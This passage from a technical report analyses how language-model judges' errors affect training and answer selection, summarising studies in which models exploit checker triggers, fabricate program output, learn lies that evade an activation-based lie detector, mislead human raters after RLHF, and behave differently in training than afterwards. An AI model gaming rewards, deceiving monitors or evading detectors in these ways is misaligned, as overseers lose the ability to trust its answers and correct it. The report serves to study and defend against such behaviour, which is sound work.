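The corrections can be badly wrong when the judge's errors depend on the content of an answer. Suppose the strict judge accepts 10% of wrong answers overall, but 90% of those that open with a confident summary. After the backward correction, a wrong answer with such an opening receives an average reward of 0.9 × 1.5 − 0.1 × 0.17 = 1.33, while a correct answer receives 1. The judge's J is still 0.6, but the model can now learn to write more wrong answers that open with confident summaries because they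 receive a higher reward than correct ones.

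## Pricing false acceptances that a model learns to produce

A false acceptance rate is an average over the wrong answers a model currently writes, and training changes those answers. Suppose only 5% of wrong answers open with the confident summary that fools the strict judge. If training raises that share to 60%, the judge's false acceptance rate climbs from 10% to about 56%, even though the judge has not changed. A developer who estimated the harm from the first measurement would underestimate it by a factor of more than five.

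### Planted errors in arithmetic

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted errors in an otherwise perfect checker and trained models on its verdicts. The models had to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers. A program can compute the correct answers, so the researchers could track how often the models were actually right as well as the rewards they received. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps with 256 answers per step, using a method closely related to GRPO, then tested them on 500 new questions.

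| The checker's planted error | Qwen, correct after training | OLMo, correct after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Accepts answers that are off by less than 10% | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing a certain polite opening word | 64.3% | 54.3% |
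| Accepts any answer containing a certain programming word | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Before training, Qwen answered 20.6% of the questions correctly and OLMo 16.2%. Random errors mostly slowed learning, as the theory of J predicts, although OLMo was still well behind after 500 steps when the checker rejected half of its correct answers. The learnable errors did far more damage. The success rate rose and then leveled off with the near-miss rule and the polite word, and it collapsed with the programming word.

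Accepting half of all wrong answers at random lowered Qwen's success rate by 3.4 percentage points, while the programming word lowered it by 85. A 4% chance of the larger drop therefore has the same expected harm as a certainty of the smaller one. The usual method of multiplying a measured error rate by a fixed amount of harm per error cannot produce this result, because a learnable error may be very rare when the developer measures it.

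The plateau occurred because the false acceptance rate under the near-miss rule climbed to almost 100% within about 50 steps. From then on, nearly every answer in a group earned the same reward, so the model had almost nothing left to learn from.

The two words had different effects because the model answered differently with each. It began with the polite word and then mostly did the arithmetic correctly. With the programming word, it wrote something that looked like a program, did not run it, and made up the output. Training rewarded these invented results, and the model lost the ability to do the sums.

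### What makes a learnable error destructive

To predict which errors would cause a collapse, Egashira and colleagues defined a measure called conditional advantage. They score each answer as GRPO would if it used the perfect checker's verdicts, then average the scores of the answers that contain the trigger. A positive result means answers with the trigger tend to be better than the model's other answers to the same question.

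They then repeated the experiment with about 60 three-word phrases, each of which appeared in 5–15% of the untrained model's answers. These are four of the runs:

| Answers containing the phrase before training | Conditional advantage | Correct after training |
|---|---|---|
| 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |

The first two phrases were almost equally associated with wrong answers, but only the more common one ruined the model. Training on correct answers made the rarer one even rarer before the model could learn to exploit it. Phrases with a positive conditional advantage became more common along with correct answers, whether or not they started out rare, and then kept the model from improving further.

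A developer cannot calculate conditional advantage without a perfect checker, but can approximate it on a labelled sample. The sample needs to show which features the falsely accepted answers share, how often the model produces those features, and whether answers that have them are usually good.

The false acceptance rate alone can rank two checkers in the wrong order. Egashira and colleagues took the near-miss rule, which accepts answers slightly above or below the truth, and changed it to accept errors in only one direction. The new checker accepted fewer wrong answers at the start and still rejected no correct ones, so it had the higher J. But it trained worse models, most clearly for OLMo. Aiming at the true answer remains a good strategy when the checker accepts errors in both directions, but the researchers suggest that when it accepts them in only one, training pushes the model towards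 consistently overestimating or underestimating.

### When a trick pays

A trick starts to spread when the judge accepts it more often than it accepts the model's ordinary answers. Each accepted answer gets a reward of 1, so the average reward for ordinary answers is the share that the judge accepts, and GRPO reinforces whatever beats the group's average. With the judge in the first table of this report, which has a false rejection rate of 20% and a false acceptance rate of 30%, ordinary answers average 0.60 on questions that the model solves 60% of the time. On questions that it solves 5% of the time, they average about 0.33, so a much less reliable trick can spread. Gupta and Joshi describe a similar pattern, in which models that could tamper with the program that graded them did so most readily when rewards for honest work were scarce.

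False rejections therefore do a second kind of harm by lowering the reward for ordinary correct answers. If the same judge rejected 60% of correct answers, ordinary answers to the easier questions would earn 0.36 instead of 0.60. A developer who tightens the threshold to block false acceptances can thus strengthen the model's incentive to use the trick, unless the stricter threshold also blocks it.

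Egashira and colleagues also tested tricks that worked only some of the time. When the programming word worked 80% of the time, neither model collapsed completely. Qwen's success fell at first, began to recover after about 100 steps, and ended below its normal level. When the word worked half the time, the models did not exploit it, and training was nearly as good as with a perfect checker.

These results partly fit the calculation. Qwen can learn to solve about 86% of the questions, so honest arithmetic eventually earns slightly more reward than a trick that works 80% of the time and much more than one that works half the time. Early in training, however, Qwen solved only about 20%, so even the weaker trick should have earned more than honest arithmetic. Qwen probably learned the arithmetic before the trick became common. Gupta and Joshi attribute the result to a low conditional advantage,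 but that measure depends only on whether the answers are truly correct, not on how often the trick works.

### Why false rejections tend to shrink

Training instead reduces false rejections that follow a pattern. In the most extreme test by Egashira and colleagues, the checker rejected every answer in English, so its false rejection rate began near 100%. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese. OLMo kept answering in English but learned to make the language detector misclassify its answers. The false rejection rate fell quickly in both cases, and both models learned the arithmetic after a delay.

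A model gains reward by avoiding false rejections and triggering false acceptances, so training tends to reduce the first and increase the second. This is the main reason to weight learnable false acceptances more heavily. The difference disappears when the model cannot avoid a false rejection. For example, if a checker rejects every answer in some subject, the model learns nothing about that subject, however long training lasts.

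The arithmetic experiments used artificial errors on one simple task, although the pattern held across three repeated runs and in a model with 32 billion parameters. Gupta and Joshi collected cases with real judges. In one study, 5 of 10 training runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly into answers that contained no solution, and the model settled on these within about 170 steps. In another, a weak judge scored medical answers against a list of criteria. Among the criteria it newly credited, the share that the answers did not meet grew from 39% to 65% during training, a trend that did not appear with a strong judge.

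### Training against a lie detector

*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, by Chris Cundy and Adam Gleave of the research organisation FAR.AI, examines a case in which the error a model can learn is lying. A missed lie is a false acceptance, so a detector that catches 90% of lies has a false acceptance rate of 10%. A false rejection is an honest answer flagged as a lie.

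Cundy and Gleave built DolusChat, a dataset of about 65,000 examples. Each example gives an AI assistant a user's question and some background facts, at least one of which the assistant has a reason to hide. Each also includes one honest answer and one that contradicts the facts. In one example, the assistant's records show that an app recommended unsuitable content to children, and the chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened.

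The researchers used 5% of the examples to build the detector, a simple statistical classifier that reads the internal activity of Llama-3.1-8B, the model in training. They then labelled most of the remaining pairs with a formula that imitates two kinds of reviewer. A cheap reviewer sees answers that the detector passes and prefers a convincing lie to the truth. An expert sees flagged answers and penalises lies. An undetected lie is worth 2, an honest answer 1 and a detected lie −1. The formula turns each pair of values into a probability, so the undetected lie beats the honest answer about 73% of the time and the detected lie about 12% of the time. (The paper gives 5% for the second figure, but the stated values imply 12%.)

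The researchers compared two ways to train on these labels. Direct preference optimization (DPO) adjusts the model to favour the preferred answer in each existing pair. The other method trains a second model to predict the labels, then uses GRPO to reward the main model's new answers based on those predictions. Only GRPO lets the main model try different lies and learn which ones earn a high reward.

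### The incentive to lie

If the detector catches a share t of lies, the average value of a lie is:

t × (−1) + (1 − t) × 2 = 2 − 3t

An honest answer is worth 1, so a lie is worth more on average only when the detection rate t is below one third. Counting how often the lie is labeled as preferred gives a similar limit of about 38%. At a detection rate of 70%, a typical lie is worth −0.1, so a model that lied at random would do much better by telling the truth.

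The models trained with GRPO nevertheless became deceptive at far higher detection rates. When the detector caught less than roughly 70–75% of lies, over 85% of the models' answers were lies. In one run with a 57% detection rate, 93% of answers were lies, compared with 8% at a 95% detection rate.

The formula assumes that the model's lies are as easy to catch as those in the dataset. A model that learns which lies pass can lower the detection rate for its own lies. If the detector catches 70% of the dataset's lies but only 10% of the model's, the model's average lie is worth 1.7. In the run with 93% lies, almost all the lies scored below the detector's threshold, which fits this explanation.

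The DPO results support the same conclusion. These models were trained on the same labels but could not experiment. Their deception rate stayed under 25% at realistic detection rates and rose gradually as detection worsened. But DPO usually produces less capable models than methods like GRPO.

Adaptation explains why lying can be worthwhile above the one-third limit, but not why lying stopped at a detection rate of around 75%. Even at a 90% detection rate, a lie that passes is worth more than the truth. One likely reason is that the reward model is trained on too few successful lies to learn what they have in common. Among the 58,500 training pairs, a detector that catches 90% of lies misses 5,850, compared with 17,550 if it catches 70%.

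Cundy and Gleave tested this by giving a reward model the exact values instead of noisy preferences, which makes the pattern easier to learn. Models trained with it remained deceptive up to a detection rate of about 75%, compared with about 60% for the ordinary reward model in that comparison. As detection fell from 88% to 70%, the share of undetected lies that this reward model recognised rose from 35% to 55%, while deception jumped from about 25% to 90%. They doubt that the rise in recognised lies is large enough to explain the jump in deception. Nobody has derived the point at which deception rises sharply, and it moved when they changed the reward model, so a developer should not assume that 75% detection is safe for other systems.

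### The pull towards the original model

Training also penalised the model for moving away from a reference model, which in this case rarely lied. It maximised the reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's answers have drifted from the reference model's. The penalty therefore counts against an unusual way of lying even when the detector misses it.

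At a detection rate of about 68%, the outcome depended largely on β. With β below 0.05, around 90% of answers were undetected lies, and at very low values the model repeated a single evasive template. As β increased, deception fell towards zero. At a detection rate of about 91%, β mattered much less. A strong penalty (high β) can therefore compensate for a mediocre detector, but only if the reference model is honest. It also limits how much the model can learn about anything else.

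### The price of a stricter detector

The detector caught about 68% of lies when its threshold flagged 0.1% of honest answers and about 91% when it flagged 1%. To catch more than 99% of lies, it had to flag over 10% of honest answers.

Among 1,000 lies and 1,000 honest answers, raising the false positive rate from 0.1% to 1% catches 230 more lies and flags 9 more honest answers. This is worthwhile unless a missed lie costs less than 0.04 times as much as a false rejection. Raising the rate from 1% to 10% catches about 80 more lies and flags 90 more honest answers, which is worthwhile only if a missed lie costs more than about 1.1 times as much as a false rejection. If only 10% of answers are lies, the two break-even ratios rise to about 0.35 and 10.

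These ratios understate the benefit of the first step because they count only the lies that the detector catches in a fixed dataset. The step also crosses the range in which GRPO went from producing mostly deceptive models to producing mostly honest ones. Catching one more lie has a very large benefit within that range and a small benefit outside it, so no single weight per missed lie fits the whole curve.

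In this case a stricter threshold would also have worked against lies that the model had already learned. Many of the lies that passed still scored higher than honest answers, so a stricter threshold could catch them, though it would also cause more false rejections. A stricter threshold would not help against a trick that makes a wrong answer look better than a correct one.

The detector also lets experts catch more lies with the same number of reviews. Suppose 10% of 120,000 answers are lies and experts can check 18,000. If they choose answers at random, they catch 15% of the lies, which is below one third, so the model still gains by lying. Cundy and Gleave calculate that using the same number of checks to build a rough detector and review everything it flags would catch about 80% of the lies. This assumes that the model does not adapt to the detector. An advantage of random checks is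 that a model cannot learn to avoid them.

### Larger models

*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, by Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, repeats the experiment with Llama models from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. The researchers adjusted the penalty during training so that every model drifted from its reference model by about the same amount. With a detector that caught 99% of the dataset's lies, undetected lies fell from 34% of answers in the smallest model to 14% in the largest, although a more capable model might be expected to find the detector's blind spots more easily.

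The researchers counted undetected lies at a fixed, more lenient setting to make the runs comparable, so these percentages do not mean that the detector's miss rate rose from 1% to 14% or more. The downward trend was reliable only at detection rates of 80% and above, and the researchers ran few experiments on the largest model.

The larger models started out more honest, and the penalty kept them close to where they started. Better rewards do not explain the improvement. At detection rates of 80% or less, larger reward models favoured undetected lies more strongly than smaller ones did, and at higher rates there was no clear trend. The improvement may not hold for a large model that starts out deceptive, or if the developer lets training move the model much further from its starting point.

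The share of honest answers a detector falsely rejects at a given detection rate also depends heavily on its training data. According to FAR.AI's summary of the study, a detector trained on DolusChat could catch 90% of lies while flagging only 0.3% of the honest answers from a Llama model and 1.9% of those from a Qwen model. At the same false acceptance rate, detectors trained on other collections of true and false statements flagged 3.7% to 14% of honest answers for Llama and at least 43% for Qwen.

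Cundy and Gleave estimate that penalising every flagged answer as a lie, instead of deferring it to an expert, would save 48,600 expert reviews in a typical run. In their first tests of this method, deception increased again when the detection rate exceeded 90%, possibly because penalties for honest answers taught the model how to avoid the detector. Hollinsworth and colleagues did not see this increase, even when the detector flagged roughly half of the honest answers. However, DolusChat measures honesty but not usefulness, so it cannot show whether penalising so many honest answers makes the model less useful.

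### Human judges

A model can also learn to exploit the errors of human judges. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) compares models' answers from before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on a reward that reflects human preferences. People had between 3 and 10 minutes to decide whether an answer was correct. After RLHF, their false acceptances increased by 24.1% on questions about long texts and by 18.3% on programming problems, while the models became no better at the tasks.

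The study also tested a detector that can find deliberately planted deception from a model's internal activity, but it did not work on these answers. If that finding holds, the results with lie detectors may not apply to models that become more persuasive without representing their answers as lies.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll have since questioned the evidence in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*. They reviewed the code and reported major bugs that made the training setup unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. They also point out that developers usually train on the verdicts of paid annotators, whose incentives and attention differ from those of ordinary users. They describe their own evidence as not comprehensive, since they did not rerun everything.

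Despite the bugs, the original measurements suggest that a model trained on a badly flawed reward can become harder for people to check, as the arithmetic experiments would predict. But the bugs make 24.1% and 18.3% poor estimates of what happens in ordinary training, so a developer who relies on human judges has to measure the change in false acceptances among their own reviewers.

### When false acceptances stay harmless

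Many false acceptances never lead to exploitation, most simply because the model does not produce the trigger. When Egashira and colleagues repeated their experiment with a version of Qwen that already followed instructions, the model never wrote the programming word, and training went as well as with a perfect checker. The same model did badly under the near-miss rule because it could already produce answers that were almost right. A developer who finds that an error is harmless with one model cannot assume it is harmless with another.

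Some triggers are hard to hit on purpose. A checker that accepted any answer within a narrow range of lengths mostly slowed learning, and its false acceptance rate usually stayed below 30%. Ranges that were wider or closer to the model's natural answer length were easier to exploit. The incomplete test suites that Zhang studied also did little harm, perhaps because the programs that passed them did not share a trick.

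A short training run without exploitation is weak evidence that a judge's biases are harmless. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which researchers planted eight biases in a judge. Models exploited six of them, after 68 to 478 steps, and never exploited the other two. A developer who stopped after 60 steps would have seen no exploitation of any of the eight.

Occasional access to a reliable check can limit the damage. Egashira and colleagues used the perfect checker once every 10 steps and the faulty one the rest of the time. Most runs that would otherwise have plateaued were then only delayed, but preventing the collapse took a perfect check every second step. In most cases the models still learned the trick, but they combined it with correct arithmetic. The faulty checker then accepted everything and provided no training signal, so further learning depended on the perfect checker alone.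 A model can therefore perform well even as the false acceptance rate rises, as long as some other source of reward still depends on being right.

Repairing the judge helps less reliably. In the study where 5 of 10 runs collapsed, retraining the judge on the tricks the researchers had found cut the average false acceptances per run from 655 to 42 and prevented the collapses. However, a new search still found tricks that the repaired judges accepted 9–31% of the time. Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that had tested any defence against exploitable false acceptances during training, each on a single task or a few models.

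### Lost usefulness or lasting deception

AI safety researchers disagree about how much harm a flawed reward does. Some think the main harm is that the model ends up less useful than it could have been. They doubt that exploitation would lead to a catastrophe without warning, because earlier, weaker models would exploit similar flaws with bad but limited results, and developers would notice. They accept that flawed rewards make a model somewhat more likely to develop dangerous goals, but do not expect this effect to be overwhelming. Others think the effect could be large, and that a model trained on bad rewards might learn to scheme against its developers.

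If lost usefulness is the only harm, the harm from exploitation is limited. A collapsed model is worthless for its task, so the developer discards it and loses the training run and some time. A plateau may do more harm in practice because it is harder to notice. Qwen's success with the polite word rose from 20.6% to 64.3% while its measured reward approached the maximum. Without an answer key, that looks like a very successful run, and the developer might release the model without knowing that it could have reached 85.6%.

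The argument that developers would notice is weakest when the same judge trains and monitors the model. In the run with 93% lies, a developer who relied on the same detector at the same threshold would have seen an almost entirely honest model. Cundy and Gleave therefore recommend a monitor that is not used in training. However, their experiment does not show that ordinary errors grow into deception, because the labels directly rewarded successful lies.

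MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), cited by Hollinsworth and colleagues, found that models that learned to exploit their rewards also developed unintended goals, and that some followed the rules during training but not afterwards. If this happens often, the cost of an exploitable false acceptance includes harm on tasks that the judge never saw. The developer can measure the lost usefulness on a labelled test set, which gives a lower bound on the cost. They would then have to add the probability of such a change multiplied by its cost, but there are no reliable estimates of either.

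## Pricing errors when a verdict approves an answer or a release

When a judge decides whether to approve an answer, the harm from a false rejection depends on what the developer does next. The developer can ask the model for another answer or send the rejected one to a stronger check. If the judge rejects a whole model, the developer can withhold it from users.

### Sampling until the judge accepts

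A developer with a cheap model can draw answers to the same question until the judge accepts one. On each draw, the model gives a correct answer that the judge accepts with probability b × (1 − FR), and a wrong answer that the judge accepts with probability (1 − b) × FA. If every draw is independent, an accepted answer is equally likely to be correct on the first try and on the hundredth:

share of accepted answers that are correct = b(1 − FR) / [b(1 − FR) + (1 − b)FA]

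average number of tries = 1 / [b(1 − FR) + (1 − b)FA]

Suppose the model is right 5% of the time, and the judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 draws, the judge accepts 45 correct answers and 95 wrong ones, so only 32% of accepted answers are correct, and each accepted answer takes about seven draws. After 50 draws, there is a 92% chance that the model has produced at least one correct answer, but the developer receives a correct one only 32% of the time. For a limited number of draws, *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) multiplies this ceiling, the share of accepted answers that are correct, by the chance that the judge accepts any answer.

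If a judge never accepts a wrong answer, its false rejections only add computation. Rejecting half of the correct answers doubles the average number of tries from 20 to 40, but the accepted answer is still correct. When a judge accepts some wrong answers, false rejections also lower quality, because each extra try is another chance for a wrong answer to pass. If the judge in the example accepted 45% of correct answers instead of 90%, the share of accepted answers that are correct would fall from 32% to 19%.

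A stricter threshold raises the ceiling but takes more tries. These figures use the bell-curve assumption and the same judge, whose d′ is about 2.56:

| Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers accepted | Accepted answers that are correct | Average tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 32% | 7 |
| 1% | 59% | 76% | 26 |
| 0.1% | 30% | 94% | 63 |

To price the errors, let K be the harm of returning a wrong answer and V the expected cost of carrying on, including the risk of accepting a wrong answer later. Rejecting a correct answer costs V. Accepting a wrong answer costs K − V more than rejecting it, because a rejection would have cost V as well. With these costs, the single-threshold formula becomes:

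accept when p ≥ 1 − V/K

If the harm from a wrong answer equals the cost of 100 tries, the best threshold for this judge accepts about 0.7% of wrong answers. V is then about 49 tries, so the judge should accept any answer that is at least 51% likely to be correct. If the harm equals the cost of 1,000 tries, V is about 120 tries and the required probability rises to 88%. The ratio of false-acceptance cost to false-rejection cost is about 1 in the first case and 7 in the second. A developer who counted a false rejection as one more try would get 100 and 1,000.

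### When a stricter threshold stops helping

Under the bell-curve assumption, a strict enough threshold brings quality as close to 100% as the developer likes. Real judges may have a lower limit, which Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, derive from the slope of the ROC curve where the judge accepts almost nothing:

highest reachable quality = slope × b / (slope × b + 1 − b)

When 5% of answers are correct, a judge can make 90% of its accepted answers correct only if it gives its highest scores to correct answers at 171 times the rate it gives them to wrong ones, a slope of 171. If a judge gives its top score to half of the correct answers and 1% of the wrong ones, and can't separate answers within that group, the slope is 50 and at most 72% of the answers it accepts will be correct.

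A developer cannot find this limit with a small trial. A budget of only a few tries requires a loose threshold, so the results depend on the other end of the ROC curve. Dorner and colleagues prove that two judges can give identical results up to a given budget, after which one improves no further and the other approaches perfect accuracy. A developer who plans a long search should therefore measure the judge at the strict threshold they will use.

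Best-of-N sampling, which draws a fixed number of answers and returns the one with the highest score, is subject to the same limit. Dorner and colleagues show that it approaches the same accuracy as sampling until acceptance, but is less accurate for the same average number of draws when the ROC curve has the usual shape.

Both methods depend on how well the judge separates answers to the same question, which a test on many different questions can overstate. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 scored four candidate responses to each of 5,000 user prompts. Its scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 overall but only 0.27 among responses to the same prompt, because much of the overall agreement came from prompts whose responses were all good or all bad. Choosing by GPT-5's scores captured 21% of the improvement that perfect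 choices would have achieved over random ones.

Ties were a large part of the problem, since the judge gave the same score to about two-thirds of the pairs. When Landesberg asked it to compare two responses directly, the captured improvement rose from 21% to 61% in a separate test on pairs. (Some of those pairs included a deliberately bad response, which made the choice easier.)

### Why later tries are riskier

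The ceiling of 32% assumes that every question is equally hard. In practice, easy questions get their accepted answers early, and the later tries go mostly to hard ones. Suppose the model is right 60% of the time on half of the questions and 5% of the time on the other half, and the judge again accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones:

| Try on which the judge accepts | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
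|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted answers that are correct | 81% | 73% | 62% | 52% | 44% |

The developer should stop retrying once the next accepted answer would do more harm than good on average. If no answer scores 0, a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong answer scores −r, another try is worthwhile only while the share in the table exceeds r/(1 + r). At r = 1 the threshold is 50%, so the developer should allow four tries. At r = 4 it is 80%, so they should allow one.

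Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this pattern in model-written programs. They drew 200 programs for each task in HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and accepted the first that passed the original tests. They then used a much larger set of tests to check whether it was correct. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the benefit of a correct one, the best number of tries was five or fewer for all four Llama and Code Llama models, even if computation was free. With a high enough penalty, the best number was zero. Newer models have since overtaken these, but the same arithmetic applies to any model whose judge accepts some wrong answers.

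Stroebl and colleagues also found that weaker models produce more false positives, while Iyengar reports that false positive rates rise with ability. The two studies measure different things. Iyengar measures the false acceptance rate used throughout this report, the share of wrong programs that are accepted, which on HumanEval was 1.5% for the small model Vicuna-7B and 31% for GPT-4o. Stroebl and colleagues measure the share of accepted programs that are wrong, which limits the accuracy repeated sampling can reach. A weak model can have the lower false acceptance rate and still do worse on this second measure. For example, if Vicuna were right 10% of the time and GPT-4o 85%, those false acceptance rates would make 12% of Vicuna's accepted programs wrong, compared with 5% of GPT-4o's.

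The best threshold for accepting an answer also depends on the number of tries. Iyengar studied an AI agent that wrote fixes for real software issues, and 32.5% of its fixes were correct on a single try. When each fix also had to score at least 0.5 from a language-model judge, the success rate fell to 25.1%. The judge had rejected about 23% of the correct fixes, and the agent had no second try to replace them. The best policies used no judge for one try, a lenient threshold for two, and a stricter one for four or more.

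This comparison counts a wrong fix and no fix as equally bad, so the judge gets no credit for catching mistakes when there is only one try. A developer who has to repair the damage from wrong fixes might still want the judge. The judge withholds about seven correct fixes for every 100 issues, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how many wrong fixes it catches and how much damage they would do.

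Iyengar's method chooses the threshold from a small labelled sample and applies it to new issues. It came within 0.33 percentage points of the best threshold in hindsight, while a fixed threshold of 0.5 fell short by 2.62 points. When the method used one pair of error rates for all issues, it fell short by 2.36 points, nearly as much as the fixed threshold. The judge was more lenient on easy issues, which the pooled rates did not reflect.

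### The same judge as reward and as selector

A judging error that ruins selection among answers may barely affect training. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, Hou (2026) used one judge for both purposes on grade-school mathematics problems, with OLMo-2 (1 billion parameters) as the model. For selection, Hou sampled 32 answers to each of 512 questions and had the judge choose one. For training, Hou used the judge's verdicts as the rewards for GRPO, then tested the trained model with a perfect checker. Where a table cell has two values, they come from two training runs.

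| Judge | Correct after selection from 32 answers | Correct after training |
|---|---|---|
| Not used | 20.9% | 18.3% |
| Perfect | 77.2% | 44.4% |
| 10% of verdicts reversed at random | 53.1% | 42.1%, 45.9% |
| Checks only the format | 21.3% | 26.0%, 22.5% |

With 10% of verdicts reversed, selection achieved 57% of the gain it would have had with a perfect judge, while training achieved 91% in one run and 106% in the other. The sampling formula accounts for much of the loss in selection. If every question had a 20.9% chance of a correct answer, only about 70% of accepted answers would be correct, and differences in difficulty between questions lower that share further. In training, correct answers still receive a higher average reward than incorrect ones when the errors are random.

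The percentages overstate the difference in one respect, because selection had much more to gain from a perfect judge. Even with the faulty judge, selection gained 32 percentage points, compared with 24 to 28 for training. The two uses were also tested on different sets of questions. Training with a perfect judge was run only once, so a retained gain of 106% means only that any loss was too small to detect.

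This doesn't show that training always tolerates errors better, because a model can exploit errors that follow a pattern but not random reversals. Developers should therefore set separate thresholds for the two uses, even when one program handles both.

### Sending doubtful answers to a stronger check

Deferral gives the developer a third option, with its own cost, C_D. If the stronger check is always right, the expected costs for an answer with probability p of being correct are:

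accept: (1 − p) × C_FA

reject: p × C_FR

defer: C_D

Accepting is cheaper than deferring when (1 − p) × C_FA is below C_D, and rejecting is cheaper when p × C_FR is below C_D. These conditions give two thresholds:

accept when p > 1 − C_D/C_FA

reject when p < C_D/C_FR

If a false acceptance costs 10, a false rejection costs 1 and deferring to a stronger check costs 0.3, the judge should accept answers whose estimated probability of being correct is above 97%, reject those below 30% and defer the rest. Without deferral, it should accept answers above 91% and reject the rest. Adding the stronger check therefore makes acceptance stricter, and it also means that many answers the judge rates as probably correct are deferred instead of rejected.

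Deferring is worthwhile for some answers only if the cost of a check, C_D, is below C_FA × C_FR/(C_FA + C_FR), which is 0.91 in this example. At or above that value, the band between the thresholds disappears. When C_D equals 0.91, checking an answer right at the single threshold has the same expected cost as accepting or rejecting it.

The next table applies these costs to the judges in the earlier worked example, with 70% of answers correct.

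| Policy | Cost per answer, d′ = 1 | Cost per answer, d′ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Best single threshold, no deferral | 0.66 | 0.40 |
| Defer every answer | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Two thresholds | 0.30 | 0.22 |

The weaker judge is now almost useless. It defers 94% of answers, which saves less than 0.01 per answer compared with checking everything, and running the judge could easily cost more than that. The better judge defers 54% and cuts the total cost by more than a quarter. When a good check is available at this price, a weak judge helps by making some checks unnecessary.

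Few stronger checks are perfect. If this one also makes each error 5% of the time, deferral costs an additional 0.05 × p × C_FR + 0.05 × (1 − p) × C_FA. The acceptance threshold falls only from 97% to 96%, but the judge should now reject anything below 55%, because sending a probably wrong answer to a fallible expert risks an expensive false acceptance.

Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, prove that two thresholds are optimal when the weak judge's stated probabilities are accurate, or calibrated. They also point out that calibration isn't enough. A useful judge must often give probabilities close to 0 or 1. A judge that gave every answer in the example a 70% chance of being correct would be perfectly calibrated, but every answer would go to the stronger check.

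Their version weights the two error rates instead of individual errors, so the developer has to convert the weights. Dividing the weight on false acceptances by the share of answers that are wrong gives the number of strong checks that one false acceptance counts as much as. With a weight of 10, that number is about 33 when 30% of answers are wrong and 100 when 10% are. Keeping the weight fixed as the model improves therefore changes how much an error counts, as does keeping a fixed cap on the false acceptance rate.

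### Keeping both error rates under a limit

A developer may not know the costs of the two kinds of error, or the judge's probabilities may be inaccurate. For these cases, Kiyani and colleagues offer a method that adjusts both thresholds during use. The developer sets one limit on the share of wrong answers accepted without a strong check and another on the share of correct answers rejected without one.

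Suppose the limit on false acceptances is 5%. Whenever a strong check finds a wrong answer, the program compares the weak judge's score for that answer with the acceptance threshold. If the score was above the threshold, the threshold rises by 0.95 of a step. If it was below, the threshold falls by 0.05 of a step. These movements balance when 5% of wrong answers score above the threshold. The program adjusts the rejection threshold by the same logic, using correct answers.

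The program always checks answers between the thresholds, but it must also check a few of the others at random. Otherwise, it could keep accepting wrong answers without finding out. If it checks 10% of the confidently accepted answers, it multiplies each threshold adjustment from these checks by ten to account for the other nine answers it didn't check.

The proof applies to a judge of any quality and to questions in any order, including when later answers depend on earlier verdicts. The limit should therefore hold even if a model adapts to the judge, though the program may then have to defer far more answers.

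The guarantee is loose for short runs because it allows each error rate to exceed its limit by an amount that shrinks as answers accumulate. With random checks on 10% of confident decisions, and at a 95% confidence level, the largest part of this allowance is about 30 percentage points after 1,000 wrong answers and 3 points after 100,000. Setting a 5% limit therefore guarantees little in the first few thousand decisions. In the experiments, the measured rates settled near their 15% targets, so the method probably does much better than its guarantee.

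Kiyani and colleagues tested it on small Sudoku puzzles, where a language model proposed one digit at a time and a single wrong digit could make the puzzle unsolvable. These are some of the results:

| Limit on both error rates | Puzzles solved | Strong checks per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Strong check on every digit | 44.2% | 5.32 |
| 1% | 43.1% | 2.87 |
| 5% | 42.1% | 2.06 |
| 10% | 39.0% | 1.24 |
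| Weak judge only | 33.6% | 0 |

A developer can use the table to choose a limit based on how many strong checks a solved puzzle is worth to them. Loosening the limit from 1% to 5% saves about 81 strong checks for each additional unsolved puzzle, and loosening it from 5% to 10% saves about 26. The first figure is rough because it rests on a difference of one percentage point, which may be partly chance. Someone who values a solved puzzle at 50 checks would choose 5%. On the hardest mathematics problems in the study, the weak judge was less decisive and the savings were smaller. The method reached 60% accuracy with 2 strong checks per problem, compared with 63.5% accuracy and 2.8 checks when every answer received a strong check.

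The limits apply only to averages over the whole run, so a judge could meet them and still make far more errors in one subject than in another. Kiyani and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest future work on thresholds that depend on the question.

*Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (Hajihashemi and Shen, 2026) addresses part of the problem by using several weak judges. Its program learns which judge to use as the questions change, and each judge has its own pair of thresholds. Hajihashemi and Shen prove limits on both error rates across the whole pool and report higher accuracy at lower cost than with any single judge.

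The program learns which judge to prefer partly from the squared difference between the judge's score and the truth, which penalises a score of 90% on a wrong answer as much as a score of 10% on a correct one. If a developer considers one kind of error more harmful and sets unequal limits, the thresholds can reflect those limits, but the choice of judge does not. When a random check finds that an accepted answer is wrong, the program uses the result to adjust its thresholds but leaves the answer accepted. In the method of Kiyani and colleagues, the strong check overrules the weak judge, which is safer when false acceptances are very harmful.

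### Releasing a whole model

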